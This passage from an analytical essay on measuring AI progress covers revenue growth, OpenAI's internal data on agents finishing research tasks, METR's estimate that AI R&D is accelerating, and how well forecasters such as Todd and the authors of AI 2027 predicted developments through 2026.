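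OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of $100 billion a year is still in Christiano's lower range and less than a thousandth of world output. If it tripled every year, it would take about six and a half years to equal today's world output. Few people would expect it to grow that fast for that long, but AI revenue could grow a great deal before the growth was obvious in GDP.

Revenue can also stay small while powerful AI exists. Davidson gave about a 15 per cent chance that when someone first built a system that could disempower humanity, AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy, excluding its work on AI research. He didn't give a higher probability because $3 trillion corresponds to only about 6 per cent of cognitive tasks, and he expected that AI would have to be able to do more than 60 per cent of them before it was that dangerous.

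The work AI does inside AI companies can be valuable without earning revenue. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). At that rate, the median researcher would use $600,000 of AI in a year of 250 working days. OpenAI earned no revenue from this use because it was using its own AI.

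### Is AI speeding up AI research?

If AI starts to improve AI, the companies doing the research should see it first. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) tries to track this with figures on how OpenAI's researchers spend their time, what they produce and how much they use AI agents. The table shows the estimated share of tasks that agents finished without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
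|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are shares of the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, not of all research, and OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Suppose an agent finishes 60 per cent of easy tasks and 20 per cent of hard ones, and four fifths of its tasks are easy. Its overall success rate is 52 per cent. A better agent finishes 70 per cent of easy tasks and 30 per cent of hard ones, but researchers now give it as many hard tasks as easy ones, so the overall rate falls to 50 per cent even though the agent has improved. The rate could also rise without any improvement in the agent if researchers learned to avoid giving it tasks that agents do badly.

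The agents' success also varied with the kind of work. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time when watching training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent when writing the code that runs finished models for users. A task that AI still does badly can hold up a whole project, so the average success rate is a poor guide to how much AI speeds up research.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's staff or 30 per cent of its computing power. If a team with agents and 60 per cent of its staff did as much as the full team without agents, the agents would be making each person about 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical, though, and people can easily misjudge how much a tool helps them.

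METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring the speed-up itself. It concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably caused most of the increase. These figures come from Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of later AI.

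Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Having METR, an independent group, see the evidence is better than relying on the company's word, but forecasters can't easily settle a disagreement using a measure that others can't reproduce.

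Research also includes choices that are hard to score automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. If good judgement about what to study becomes the bottleneck, research may speed up less than success on coding tasks suggests. Even so, research speed-up is probably the most useful early measure for someone worried about a sudden capabilities takeoff, because research is the process that could make AI progress much faster.

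### How forecasts have done

Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with earlier predictions and found that nearly everyone had underestimated it. Company leaders were the main exception, and they were only slightly too optimistic. In August 2025 Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026.

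Revenue also grew faster than most people expected. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed that by July. Todd had predicted $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year, which may prove too high.

Not all forecasts were too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7 per cent. Forecasts for most other tests were also fairly close, though forecasters underestimated progress on a hacking test by 20 percentage points. Forecasters may be reasonably good at predicting scores for the end of a year but much worse over longer periods in which progress speeds up.

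A single forecast can also be too fast on one measure and too slow on another. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, described AI surpassing people within a few years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened and found progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75 per cent. Yet the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Mowshowitz also considers METR's twofold speed-up to be several months ahead of the scenario. Whether the world is "on track for AI 2027" could therefore depend on the measure used.

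Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Anyone who had forecast only those two measures would have had an excellent record through October 2026 without foreseeing the rise in mathematics scores or revenue.
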